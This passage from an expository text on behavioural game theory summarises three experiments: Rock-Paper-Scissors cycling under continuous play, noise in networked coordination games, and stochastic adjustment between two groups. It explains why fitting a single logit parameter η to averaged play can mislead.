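Averages can also hide changes in play over time. Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins tested this with Rock-Paper-Scissors in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2014). Eight subjects each played continuously against the whole group and saw a live map of the payoffs, so they could respond to the population state without guessing it. When the software let them change strategy only gradually, the group's strategy shares cycled clearly, and the direction and size of the cycles agreed with standard learning models. When they could switch instantly, the cycles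 were faster and more erratic. In control treatments with separate rounds, cycles were weak or absent.

Average play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, although the average over the theoretical cycle captured some regularities that the equilibrium did not. Fitting η to such averages by maximum likelihood would be misleading, because the method assumes that people respond to a fixed state.

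Coordination experiments can test the choice rule by comparing each decision with the payoffs that the person faced at the time. Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax did this in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (2016), with subjects who interacted in networks. About 96% of decisions were best responses to the others' previous choices. Deviations were less frequent when they meant giving up more payoff, as logit choice implies. Deviation rates also differed between people and depended on the payoffs they had recently received. A model with a single η for everyone leaves out both effects.

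Wooyoung Lim and Philip Neary, in *An experimental investigation of stochastic adjustment dynamics* (2016), studied a larger coordination game between two groups who preferred different actions. Here too, most people best-responded to the current state. But how often people deviated depended on the payoff of the best response, not on the payoff of the action they deviated to, and it differed between the groups. Under the logit rule, the frequency of deviations depends only on the difference between the two payoffs, so a rise in the deviation's payoff should have made it more common.
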